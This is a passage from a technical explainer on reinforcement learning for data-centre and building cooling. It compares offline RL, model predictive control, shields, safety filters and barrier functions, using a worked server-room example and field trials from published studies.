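The other way to reduce this loss is to choose a better range. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known bound on the sim-to-real gap for uniform randomization grows with N³ × log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Going from three candidates to 30 makes that expression about 3,000 times larger, partly because uniform randomization does not use data the plant has already produced. With a few weeks of temperature and command records, the engineers could tell whether the server room's b is nearer 0.018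 or 0.022 and concentrate the training there.

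## Learning from plant records instead of a simulator

Plant records can replace a simulator as well as narrow its range. Operators use records when they have no simulator they would trust with a hard limit. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the normal situation for server rooms, where a simulator needs a lot of calibration and still differs greatly from the real system. Records are easy to get because most plants already log their readings and commands every few minutes. Offline RL trains a policy on these logs without trying any commands on the plant during training.

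The plant's log covers only what the old controller did, so if a setpoint never moved, no algorithm can work out its effect from the log alone.

### Commands that never varied

Suppose the engineers want to learn the server room's equation from records. They know its form,

T(next) = T + a × Q − b × u

but not b or a, the warming per kilowatt of heat. The old controller always matched the cooling to the heat load, so u equals Q throughout the log and the temperature never changes. These records imply that a equals b and nothing more. The three models below all fit them perfectly. The predictions are for a room at 26.6 °C with a load of 100 kW.

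| Model | Prediction for 80 kW of cooling | Prediction with the cooling off |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.02 (correct) | 27.0 °C | 28.6 °C |
| a = b = 0.005 | 26.7 °C | 27.1 °C |
| a = b = 0 | 26.6 °C | 26.6 °C |

An energy-saving policy trained on the last model would turn the cooling off. Another year of the same records would not determine b, but a single step at 90 kW would, because the room would warm by 0.2 °C, which is possible only if b is 0.02.

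Knowledge of the physics can also make up for missing data. If the engineers already know that a is 0.02, they can work out b even from the steady records. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) makes this argument for data centres in general. Routine rule-based control produces records with little variety, and a model that must obey physical constraints can go wrong in fewer ways where data is sparse.

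### How offline RL treats unfamiliar commands

Many RL algorithms estimate a value V(s, u), the total future reward from giving command u in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ × V(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but π(s′) is the command the new policy would give next. The old controller may never have given that command, so the command's value is a guess. As in a simulator, training favors commands whose value it overestimates, and here each overestimate also raises the value of the step before. If every guess were one unit too high, the excess could build up to 99 units with γ = 0.99. In ordinary RL, the policy would try the command, and a worse result than predicted would correct the estimate, but in offline RL that happens only once the policy is running the plant.

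Offline algorithms have several ways to prevent this. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of commands that are missing from the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating their value at all. Other methods train several networks and penalize commands on which the networks disagree. A simpler method, TD3+BC, keeps the policy near the recorded command u by maximizing

λ × V(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − u)²

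Suppose the logged command is 100 kW of cooling, and each kilowatt cut from it raises the first term by 20. Cutting x kW then adds 20x to the objective and subtracts x², so the best cut is 10 kW. Halving λ would reduce the best cut to 5 kW.

A policy that stays near the recorded commands can still let the temperature drift far from the recorded temperatures. For example, cutting the cooling by 10 kW has the same effect as the fouled coil and takes the room from 25 °C to its limit in 50 minutes. If the old controller always held the room at 25 °C, the log also has no commands for a room at 26 °C for the policy to imitate.

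### A policy for two working server rooms

Zhan and colleagues trained a policy to control the cooling in two rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, whose servers run a video-sharing website. Each room has ten or eleven units that cool air with chilled water and blow it into the cold aisles, where the servers draw it in. Previously, a PID controller on each unit set its fan speed and water valve. The new policy sets all the fan speeds and valve openings together, up to 22 values, every five minutes. They trained it on 20 months of records from room A and 15 months from room B, about 320,000 samples in total. These records covered only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings because the old controllers' setpoints had rarely changed.

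The temperature limits enter training only through the reward. It subtracts a term for fan power, which grows with the cube of the fan speed, a term for the valve openings, and this penalty for each cold-aisle sensor:

β × ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

With β = 1, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. The policy therefore loses some reward as it approaches the limit, but no temperature is forbidden. A similar penalty applies to the air that leaves each cooling unit.

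Before training the policy, Zhan and colleagues fitted a model of how heat moves through the room. The model is a graph neural network in which each sensor and each cooling unit is a point. Lines join neighbouring sensors, and join each unit to the sensors it affects. The network describes each point by combining its data with that of the points joined to it, so it does not have to learn from limited data which unit cools which aisle. A small extra network adds the water temperature and the server power, which the policy cannot control. The output is a latent representation, a set of numbers z that summarizes the readings and the command. Training also requires that a decoder can reconstruct the original data from z.

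Two further networks predict how z changes. The forward model f predicts the change from the present state to the next, and the reverse model g predicts the change back. Training penalizes

‖f(z) + g(z + f(z))‖²

which is zero when g exactly undoes f. If f predicts that the room will cool by 0.2 °C, g should predict 0.2 °C of warming from there. If g predicts 0.3 °C, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. Zhan and colleagues call this condition time-reversal symmetry, after the principle that the basic laws of physics stay the same when time runs backwards. Heat does not flow backwards in a real room, and the condition does not require it to. It only makes two models agree about the same step, which discourages them from fitting accidental patterns in the log. In tests on room B's records, leaving out either the graph structure or the symmetry condition made the predictions clearly worse, especially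 several steps ahead.

Finally, the policy learns in the latent space, so V takes z as input instead of the raw readings. The policy maximizes the TD3+BC expression minus the symmetry penalty for its own command. If the forward and reverse models disagree about a command, that command is probably unlike anything in the log, and the policy avoids it. But agreement does not prove that a prediction is right. For example, the server room model with a = b = 0 meets the condition perfectly because it predicts no change in either direction.

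Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods in a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the other methods might have overheated a working data centre. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. CQL and an RL method originally designed for simulators saved energy but exceeded the limit, while Zhan and colleagues' policy stayed within it. CQL is conservative about unfamiliar commands, but a familiar command can still provide too little cooling for a hot room. The testbed records covered more varied loads and settings than the production records, so the comparison does not show how well the other methods would perform with narrower data.

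### The savings and the missing violations

The main results from the data centre are the energy use of the cooling units as a percentage of the servers' energy use:

| Units under the policy | When | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID control) | Two days in May | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| 4 | Three days in May | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| 6 | Six days in September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
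| All | One day in November (A), two days from late October (B) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report these reductions as savings of 14 to 21%. These percentages apply only to the units inside the room. When the policy controlled all the units in room A, the savings equaled about 1% of the servers' energy use.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) uses a simulated building to show that measured savings depend on how much of the building is counted. A controller that runs one quarter of the building appears to save $1.83 on heating over five days. The rest of the building loses heat to that quarter and costs $1.21 more to heat, so the real saving is $0.62. Zhan and colleagues avoided this error within the room by counting every cooling unit, including those still under PID control. They did not count the chillers,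 and the policy could have shifted work to them because it saved fan power partly by opening the water valves wider. However, the chilled water's temperature and pump speed stayed stable when the policy took over all the units, which suggests that it did not simply move the work to the chillers.

The comparison periods are a weakness, since the 21% figure comes from comparing one day in November with a few hours in May. However, energy use also fell clearly at the handovers in October and November, while the server load stayed stable.

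Zhan and colleagues observed no violations, defined as cold-aisle temperatures above 25 °C, in over 2,000 hours of operation during 2024. This threshold is an operating target two degrees below the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, so a brief crossing would have done little harm. The policy also had no need to run close to the threshold, and in a 48-hour comparison it kept the cold aisles slightly cooler than the PID controllers had. The record is therefore good evidence that the policy works in ordinary operation, but it can only put a statistical bound on rare failures and is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a room that is already too warm.

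The main safeguard was gradually increasing the number of units the policy controlled. The data centre's operator let the team control four units at first and left the others under PID control. Before deployment, the team evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their commands. During operation, the software averaged each command with the previous four to prevent abrupt changes.

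Averaging also slows the response to a sudden load. If the policy in the server room example raises its command from 100 to 120 kW when the 130 kW computing job starts, the equipment receives 104, 108 and 112 kW over the next three steps. The room warms by 1.32 °C over those steps, compared with 0.6 °C without averaging.

Zhan and colleagues do not describe an automatic return to PID control. They acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety in some conditions, and they plan to add explicit constraints.

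### Ten networks and a filter

The system that Luo and colleagues ran in Trane's two buildings handles limits more directly. For each candidate command, every network in an ensemble of ten predicts the average power use and the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The system has no separate policy network. The ten neural networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order.

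The training targets are the values logged over the following 15 minutes. No target depends on another estimate, so errors cannot build up from step to step as they do with V. However, the networks cannot predict more than 15 minutes ahead.

For each reading with an upper limit, the system keeps a command only if

μ + α × σ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is 1. Suppose the networks predict a peak of 26.7 °C for a common setting, with a spread of 0.1 °C, and 26.5 °C for a rare setting, with a spread of 0.6 °C. With a limit of 27 °C, the common setting passes at 26.8 °C. The rare one fails at 27.1 °C, although its average prediction is cooler.

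When the system ranks the remaining commands by predicted energy, it also penalizes those with a larger spread. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead explores by choosing at random from the commands that pass the filter, favoring those that look efficient but uncertain. The networks retrain daily on all the data so far, including the results of this exploration.

Setting α to 1 leaves a thin margin for a hard limit. Even if the real errors were normally distributed and σ described them correctly, a command that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. The spread can also be misleadingly small, because networks that have all learned to ignore a command will make similar predictions about its effect.

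Luo and colleagues found that their networks often ignored the commands. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed in the records, and a network could predict energy use well from the plant's state alone. The usual measure of accuracy on recorded data did not reveal the problem.

The engineers therefore wrote tests of cause and effect. In one test, they took a recorded situation with the chiller setpoint at 42 °F, changed only that setpoint by half a degree, and compared the change in predicted energy with the change they expected. In another, they changed the number of chillers. One chiller used less energy than two when the building needed about 700 kW of cooling, but more at 2,800 kW. The engineers combined a few dozen such relationships, drawn from expert knowledge and records, into an overall score, which became the main criterion for deploying a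 new model.

Two changes helped the networks learn these effects. Engineers selected the inputs for each group of predictions, and used only 50 of the 176 available readings. They accepted that this sometimes made the networks less accurate on recorded data. They also discarded the old controller's records and trained only on data from the new system's own cautious experiments on the plant, although they had about ten times as much of the old data.

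### Three months of alternating days

One site was a university chiller plant that served several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the new system and the old controller alternated daily for three months, so both ran in similar weather and on similar days of the week. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change of controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences.

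The new system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water and reduced total power. Savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near capacity and there was little left to optimize.

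The alternating days make this better evidence of energy savings than Zhan and colleagues' comparisons across months. The safety record was weaker, since the system broke its measurement limits about as often as the old controller did. If the system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old controller automatically took over again.

Luo and colleagues could not determine which parts of their design mattered. The weather varied, sensors drifted and technicians recalibrated them, and each version of the design would have needed its own long trial.

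### Whether the job needs reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues chose RL partly because they thought MPC would need a detailed physical model of every building. Google had already run MPC without one. In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described a trial on a large server floor with dozens of cooling units. Their controller learned a linear model in three hours:

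x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + … + A₅x(t−5) + B₁u(t−1) + … + B₅u(t−5) + C × d(t−1)

Here x contains temperatures and air pressures, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the server power and water temperature. Each step lasts 30 seconds. The entries of the matrices A, B and C determine how strongly each quantity affects the next readings. Lazic and colleagues set most of them to zero, reasoning that a sensor responds only to nearby units. They used the same values for similar parts of the floor, so that data from one row of the floor helped estimate the values for the others.

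The researchers collected the data by changing every fan speed and valve opening at random, in small steps and within a range that past operation suggested was safe. They then compared this model with two others, each of which controlled the floor for about a day. The costs below cover fan power and water, in arbitrary units, and include only readings close to target.

| Training data | Average cost | Share of readings close to target |
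|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110.2 | 86% |
| One week of PID records | 117.9 | 77% |
| Three hours of commands that looked best at the time | 140.4 | 88% |

The model trained on random changes was the cheapest at every combination of server load and water temperature compared. The PID records contained 56 times as much data, but the PID controllers had kept a fixed difference between the supply air temperature and the water temperature. A model trained on those records could learn that difference instead of the effect of the valves, or learn to predict that nothing ever changes, like the a = b = 0 model of the server room.

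Lazic and colleagues estimated that their MPC controller could cut the floor's cooling costs by about 9% compared with PID control. They based the estimate on short runs and said a precise figure would need longer experiments. PID control was still cheaper when both the load and the water temperature were low.

This result undermines the argument that MPC needs a detailed physical model, but a linear model might not have worked in Trane's buildings, where a second chiller wasted energy at low load and saved energy at high load. A single linear model cannot represent this because it gives the second chiller the same effect at every load. Lazic and colleagues suggested a mixture of linear models for different conditions, and expected a neural network to need more than a few hours of exploration.

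Zhan and colleagues object more broadly that such models scale poorly and cannot capture complex heat flows. The number of cooling units on Google's floor is evidence against the claim about scale. The Zhan group's policy did outperform a version of the Google method in the testbed, but the testbed had only one cooling unit, so the comparison could not test how well either method coordinates many.

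In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in the same occupied house. Neither method used a simulator. MPC saved 18.1% of the heating energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%), but these intervals are too wide to show which saved more. The team estimated that a new installation would take about nine days of work with MPC and six with RL. RL kept the house cooler, especially while it was still adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. A controller in a plant with a hard limit would be most likely to violate it during this early period.

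The wider literature does not settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 control studies. Of these, 18 had only simulated results and five ran on physical hardware or at a working site. Reported savings overlapped almost completely across families of methods.

Mulayim and colleagues point out that the boundary between MPC and RL with a learned model is blurry, so it can be uncertain whether a controller counts as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as RL, but would count Google's data centre cooling only if a public primary source showed that the controller was not simply predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one behind Google's 2018 autonomous cooling system, and Lazic and colleagues call their MPC controller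 an RL agent.

The data probably matters more than the type of algorithm. Lazic et al. and Luo et al. used different algorithms on different equipment, and both got better results from a small amount of deliberately varied data than from a much larger log of routine operation. Zhan et al. succeeded without such experiments, perhaps because they built knowledge of the room's layout into their model and kept the policy close to past commands.

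Experiments on a plant with a hard limit can push it past that limit. In the published peer reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, one reviewer asked whether safety during exploration depended only on small command steps, or whether anyone also monitored temperatures at critical points. In the server room, an hour at 90 kW would overheat the room even if commands were limited to a range of 90 to 110 kW. A separate temperature check therefore has to be able to override an experiment before the room gets too hot.

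## Shields and safety filters that correct unsafe commands

Shields and safety filters check each command before it reaches the equipment. An override that waits for a high temperature can act too late, when no command is strong enough to keep the room within its limit. A shield uses a formal safety rule and a model of the plant to block or replace unsafe commands. A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to satisfy a continuous safety condition. Both work with any policy because they don't depend on how it computes its commands.

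### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if some available sequence of commands keeps the plant within its limits from then on. Suppose a 130 kW computing job will run in the server room for an hour, or 12 steps. At full cooling, the simulated room warms by 0.2 °C per step, or 2.4 °C over the job, so it must start the job at 24.6 °C or cooler to stay at or below 27 °C.

Five minutes before the job, the room is at 24.6 °C under the usual 100 kW load, and the policy commands 90 kW of cooling. The room warms to 24.8 °C, which is still more than two degrees below the limit. But the command has made a later breach unavoidable, because the room will now be at 27.2 °C or more when the job ends, whatever the policy does next.

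With the fouled coil (b = 0.018), the room warms by 0.44 °C per step at full cooling, or 5.28 °C over the job. If the job starts at 24.6 °C, the room exceeds its limit after about 27 minutes and ends at 29.88 °C. The safe starting temperature was 21.72 °C.

Engineers can calculate the highest recoverable temperature for each time step by working backwards from the end of the job. For each step back through the job, they subtract the amount the room warms during that step at full cooling. For each step back before the job starts, they add the temperature drop that full cooling can produce under the usual load, up to the limit.

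| Time | Simulator (b = 0.020) | Fouled coil (b = 0.018) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 45 minutes before the job | 27.0 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 1 hour before | 27.0 °C | 23.64 °C |
| 30 minutes before | 27.0 °C | 22.68 °C |
| Start of the job | 24.6 °C | 21.72 °C |
| Halfway through | 25.8 °C | 24.36 °C |
| End of the job | 27.0 °C | 27.0 °C |

An hour before the job, a room at 25 °C is recoverable with a clean coil but not with a fouled one. If jobs can start without notice, the room must always be at or below the table's temperature limit for the start of a job.

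### Shields from a formal rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how software can compute a shield from a written rule. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

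They wrote the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its first three parts are:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every moment", X means "one second later", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The last line therefore means that when a valve closes, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A fourth part likewise requires an opened valve to stay open for two more seconds.

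The method also needs an abstract model of the plant. For the tank, the model covers only how the water level can change and ignores the heater. It can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real tank might do.

Software then combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. The environment chooses the flows, within the ranges in the model, and the controller chooses the valve position. The controller loses if the rule is broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does. To find it, the software starts with all the states that satisfy the rule, removes any state in which every command could lead out of the set, and repeats the removal until the set stops changing. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

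The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield also stops the valve from closing below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again.

A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe commands to choose from, which is often called action masking. A shield placed after the policy passes safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones, and it also works with a policy that has finished training. The policy can send this shield a ranked list of commands, and the shield uses the first safe one. Luo and colleagues' system discarded candidate commands, which is similar to masking, but it relied on neural network predictions for the next 15 minutes and had no winning region to cover what came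 later.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks a command only if, under the model, that command could lead to a breach the controller could not prevent. The safety guarantee also depends on the model. If the real tank behaves in a way the model excludes, the game counts that as a win for the controller, so the shield offers no protection from then on. With an inflow of 3 litres per second, for example, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds.

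Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulation, on the tank, two small grid worlds, a car and an Atari submarine game. The shielded policies never broke their rules, and most also learned faster.

A shield for the server room would need a model with fairly narrow temperature bands. Suppose the bands are 0.5 °C wide. Under the usual load, full cooling lowers the temperature of the room with the fouled coil by 0.16 °C per step, so if the room starts at 27 °C, it moves to 26.84 °C, which is in the same band. Because the model stores only the band, it allows the possibility that the room stays there forever. The shield would then treat cooling the room before a job as impossible.

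Narrower bands solve this problem but make the game larger. Dividing each of the 50 readings that Luo and colleagues used into ten bands would give 10⁵⁰ combinations. The abstract model can leave out readings that are irrelevant to the safety rule, so shields are most practical when the rule depends on only a few readings.

### Shields that allow some risk

An ordinary shield blocks a command if there is any chance, however small, that it will make a breach unavoidable. In a plant where a pump could fail at any moment, that might rule out every command. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) used formal verification to compute the probability of a breach after each command. They tested the resulting shield on the game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots, where learning needed far fewer episodes with the shield.

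A common type of shield compares each command with the safest one available. It might allow up to twice the safest command's risk of an eventual breach, so if that risk is 0.1%, a command with a 0.2% risk is acceptable. But at the next step, the safest command may already carry a 0.2% risk, so five such choices in a row could raise the risk to 3.2%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that shields of this kind do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

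They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still leave every safe policy alone. In the server room, suppose each day is dry or humid with equal probability, and an energy-saving setting has a 1% chance of causing a breach on either kind of day. The owner accepts a daily risk of 0.5%. A policy that uses the setting on only one kind of day meets this limit, but a policy that uses it every day does not. When a policy chooses the setting on a dry day, the shield has no information about what the same policy would do on a humid one. To keep the risk within 0.5%, the shield must block the setting on one kind of day, which interferes with the safe policy that uses it only on those days.

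In experiments by Heck and colleagues, a shield that made a pessimistic assumption about the choices it could not observe allowed only the same commands as an ordinary shield. An optimistic assumption blocked only a few clearly dangerous commands and gave a weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues preferred shields that fix in advance which risks to allow, such as using the setting only on dry days, and add more permitted choices from a log or during operation. These shields stay within the limit and are much less restrictive, but they can need a large set of recorded situations.

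Sensor noise is another source of uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield that accounts for it and makes the policy safer without classifying every command as simply safe or unsafe. For a hard limit, all of these probabilistic methods still require the owner to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the probabilities are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them.

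### A safety layer with a one-line correction

Many plants have continuous commands, such as a cooling power anywhere between 0 and 120 kW, so a shield cannot list them all. Dalal and colleagues instead add a final layer to the policy that moves an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. Their method assumes that the measured quantity changes roughly in proportion to the command:

c(next) ≈ c + g · a

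Here c is the quantity with the limit, a is the list of commands, and g is a list of sensitivities that a small neural network computes from the state. If the limit is C, the corrected command is

a* = a − λ × g, where λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C)/(g · g))

If the predicted value is within the limit, λ is zero and the command stays as it was.

This model predicts no change when the command is zero, but the server room warms by 2 °C per step with the cooling off. To apply the formula to the room, let a be the cooling above or below the 100 kW that balances the usual load, so that g = −0.02. Suppose the room is at 26.6 °C and the policy requests 60 kW, or a = −40. The predicted temperature is 27.4 °C, which is 0.4 °C above the limit. This gives λ = 0.4/0.0004 = 1,000 and a* = −40 + 20 = −20, or 80 kW of cooling. With several actuators, the largest correction goes to the one with the strongest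 effect on the temperature, regardless of its running cost.

The formula applies when at most one limit requires a correction at a time. If several do, the software has to solve a small optimization problem at every step.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulation, on a ball and a spaceship that had to reach targets without touching the walls. It prevented every violation in ten training runs on each of four tasks. When they used penalties in the reward instead, some violations still occurred at all six safety margins they tried. The layer started its corrections slightly before the object reached a wall, which left some room for braking.

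They also found that a more accurate model did not always make a better filter. Collecting data by holding one random command for a whole episode improved the model's predictions but produced a worse filter than choosing a new random command at every step. As with the data centre records, variety in the commands was more useful than a good fit to the logged data.

The layer predicts only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues accept that some actions have long-term effects, but argue that in physical systems such as cooling, a correction over one or a few steps is usually enough if the limit includes some slack. The hour-long job would need 2.4 °C of slack even with a clean coil, so without a forecast the layer would have to keep the room at or below 24.6 °C all the time.

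### Barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the plant is from the edge of its safe set. For the server room, the simplest choice is h = 27 − T, which is positive below the limit and negative above it. The filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h

where α is the share of the remaining margin that the room may use up in one step. With α = 0.5, a room at 26 °C may warm to 26.5 °C, then to 26.75 °C and then to 26.875 °C, but never beyond 27 °C. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value, so it cannot become negative. Control engineers call this property forward invariance, meaning that a plant that starts in the safe set stays there.

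In the room's equation, the condition becomes

u ≥ (0.02 × Q − α × h)/b

At 26 °C with the usual load, the numerator is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the cooling must be at least 75 kW in the simulator's model and 83.3 kW with the fouled coil. The filter raises any lower command to this minimum and does not change higher commands.

If the load jumps to 160 kW, the minimum cooling is 135 kW in the simulator's model, and no available command satisfies the condition. Full cooling would leave the room at 26.8 °C after five minutes and 27.6 °C after ten. A filter that checked only whether the next temperature was at most 27 °C would accept 110 kW without warning. When the barrier condition has no solution, the filter can apply full cooling and raise an alarm, but somebody has to reduce the load or another controller has to take over.

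The distance to the limit is not always a suitable barrier function, because the guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has a command that satisfies the condition. For the hour-long job, h must instead be the distance to the highest recoverable temperature in the table above. If the simulated room starts the job at 24 °C, h = 0.6. At full cooling, the room temperature and the highest recoverable temperature both rise by 0.2 °C per step, so h stays the same and some command always satisfies the condition.

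Su and colleagues credit shields, projection, and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer with guaranteeing hard limits. Projection replaces a command with the nearest one in a safe set. They consider barrier functions and penalties weaker because these only encourage safe behaviour. That description fits a barrier function used as part of the training reward, but a filter that enforces the barrier condition on every command guarantees the limit if its model is right.

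### Looking further ahead

Reachability analysis computes a plant's recoverable states in the same way as the server room table. With more variables, software usually does this on a grid. At 100 points per variable, three variables give a million grid points and six give a trillion. The method therefore suits a room described by its temperature, load and water temperature better than a plant with dozens of interacting variables.

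A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole set of safe states. At each step, it searches for command sequences that keep the forecast within the limits and end in a state already known to be recoverable. It picks the sequence whose first command is closest to the policy's command and sends that first command to the plant. The calculation resembles MPC, except that MPC picks the sequence that scores best on the control objective.

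Suppose that 15 minutes before the long job, the simulated room is at 25 °C and the policy requests 70 kW. The room would warm to 25.6 °C, so a filter that looks one step ahead would accept the command. But ten minutes of full cooling would then lower the temperature only to 24.8 °C, and the room would be at 27.2 °C by the end of the job. The predictive filter raises the command to 80 kW. The room then warms to 25.4 °C, cools to 24.6 °C by the start of the job, and is at exactly 27 °C when the job ends.

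If the search fails at the next step, perhaps because it runs out of time, the filter can continue with the rest of the previous sequence. This is why the sequence must end in a recoverable state. The method needs a load forecast and an optimization at every step, but five minutes is usually plenty of time.

### A data centre filter based on physics

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a single data hall and tests it in the EnergyPlus simulator. Every 15 minutes, the policy sets the temperature and flow of the cold air, and the air in the hot zone must stay at or below 32 °C. If a model predicts a higher temperature, the filter searches for the smallest change to the two settings that would keep the air within the limit.

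The model comes from the conservation of energy. Once the hall has settled, its temperature is

T = T_in + k × P/f

where T_in is the temperature of the cold air, P is the servers' power, f is the airflow and k is a constant. Halving the airflow therefore doubles the temperature rise. Suppose the supply air is at 20 °C and the hall is normally at 28 °C, a rise of 8 °C. At half the airflow, the rise is 16 °C and the hall reaches 36 °C. A linear model that is accurate near the normal airflow would predict only 32 °C, which is exactly the limit.

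Engineers know the form of the equation, so they only have to fit the constant, and they can do that with records from safe operation. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network. When they trained the network only on safe records, it predicted unsafe states poorly. Its average error fell to within 0.5 °C only after they added data from random commands that overheated the simulated hall. They also fitted a version of the physical model that described how the hall warms and cools between decisions, and its average error was below 0.9 °C with safe records alone.

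The policy first learned to imitate the existing controller, then trained for 50 simulated days with the filter in place. In a hall cooled by chilled water, the filter with the more detailed physical model left five violations, 99% fewer than the roughly 500 that occurred with penalties in the reward. A filter with a linear model like that of Dalal and colleagues also left about 500. With another type of cooling system, the physics-based filter had 94.5% fewer violations than the penalties. The more basic physical model, which assumed that the hall always settled within 15 minutes, left hundreds of violations.

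Those tests held the server load constant between decisions. Wang and colleagues also ran the filter with load recorded at a real data centre, where it could change every minute. To allow for these changes, they built another version of the filter that assumed the load would rise as steeply as it ever had from the same level in four days of records.

| Method | Violations | Average power, kW |
|---|---|---|
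| Penalty in the reward | 3,446 | 79.5 |
| Filter, constant load assumed | 42 | 81.3 |
| Filter, steepest recorded rise assumed | 18 | 82.2 |

The cautious load assumption more than halved the remaining violations and increased power use by about 1%. All three policies used over a quarter less power than the simulator's built-in controller.

Eighteen violations are still too many for a hard limit. The filter made no correction when its prediction was just below 32 °C, so an ordinary prediction error could put the hall over the limit. Most of the remaining violations were indeed smaller than 1 °C. The filter could also fail if the load rose more steeply than it did in the four days of records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee zero violations and suggest a standby cooling unit for the rare violations that the filter does not prevent.

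### Barrier tests on a real vehicle

In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) used a barrier function on a real heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. Their learning algorithm searched for the most efficient subcooling setpoint, which is how far the liquid refrigerant should cool below its condensing temperature. A higher setpoint raises the pressure after the compressor, which must not exceed a limit.

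Their barrier function does not filter each command. It controls how boldly the algorithm explores:

B = −(1/ζ) × log(γh/(1 + γh))

Here h is the distance to the pressure limit, and the constants ζ and γ set the shape of the curve. B grows rapidly as h approaches zero. When the algorithm tries a setpoint closer to the limit than any before it, the step size is inversely proportional to B. In the simulation, the step had shrunk to about 0.2 °C when the pressure was 1 bar below its limit, and exploration stopped there.

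The simulation was a demanding test because the pressure reached its limit at 25 °C, close to the best setpoint of 24 °C. The method settled on 23.7 °C after 18 trials, none of which broke the limit. Random exploration and a method that tried the most uncertain setpoints both broke the limit and needed more trials.

The hardware tests took place on a vehicle test bench in a climatic chamber. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) report the fullest results in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*. They ran the method at three operating points, with air at 35 or 40 °C and pressure limits of 19, 21 and 23 bar. At each point, it found a setpoint within 2% of the best efficiency in only seven or eight trials and kept to the pressure limit.

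On the vehicle, however, with a pressure limit of 21 bar, the best setpoint was 14.4 °C, far below the 25.3 °C at which the pressure would have reached the limit. The algorithm tried nothing above 18.7 °C, because its estimates did not favor higher setpoints. The hardware tests therefore show that the method can run on a real machine, but they barely tested whether it keeps the pressure within the limit. Garg and colleagues also left two other safety limits, on the compressor's outlet temperature and on the state of the refrigerant, to the vehicle's existing safety algorithm.

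Their approach measures the pressure on the real machine, so it does not depend on a simulator. But it needs a safe starting setpoint, a pressure that rises or falls steadily with the setpoint, and conditions that stay constant for the several minutes each trial takes. It also uses the average pressure after the system has settled, so a brief peak on the way to a new setpoint would not affect the next step. The approach is therefore better suited to tuning a setpoint than to controlling a server room whose load can jump at any moment.

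### When the filter's model is wrong

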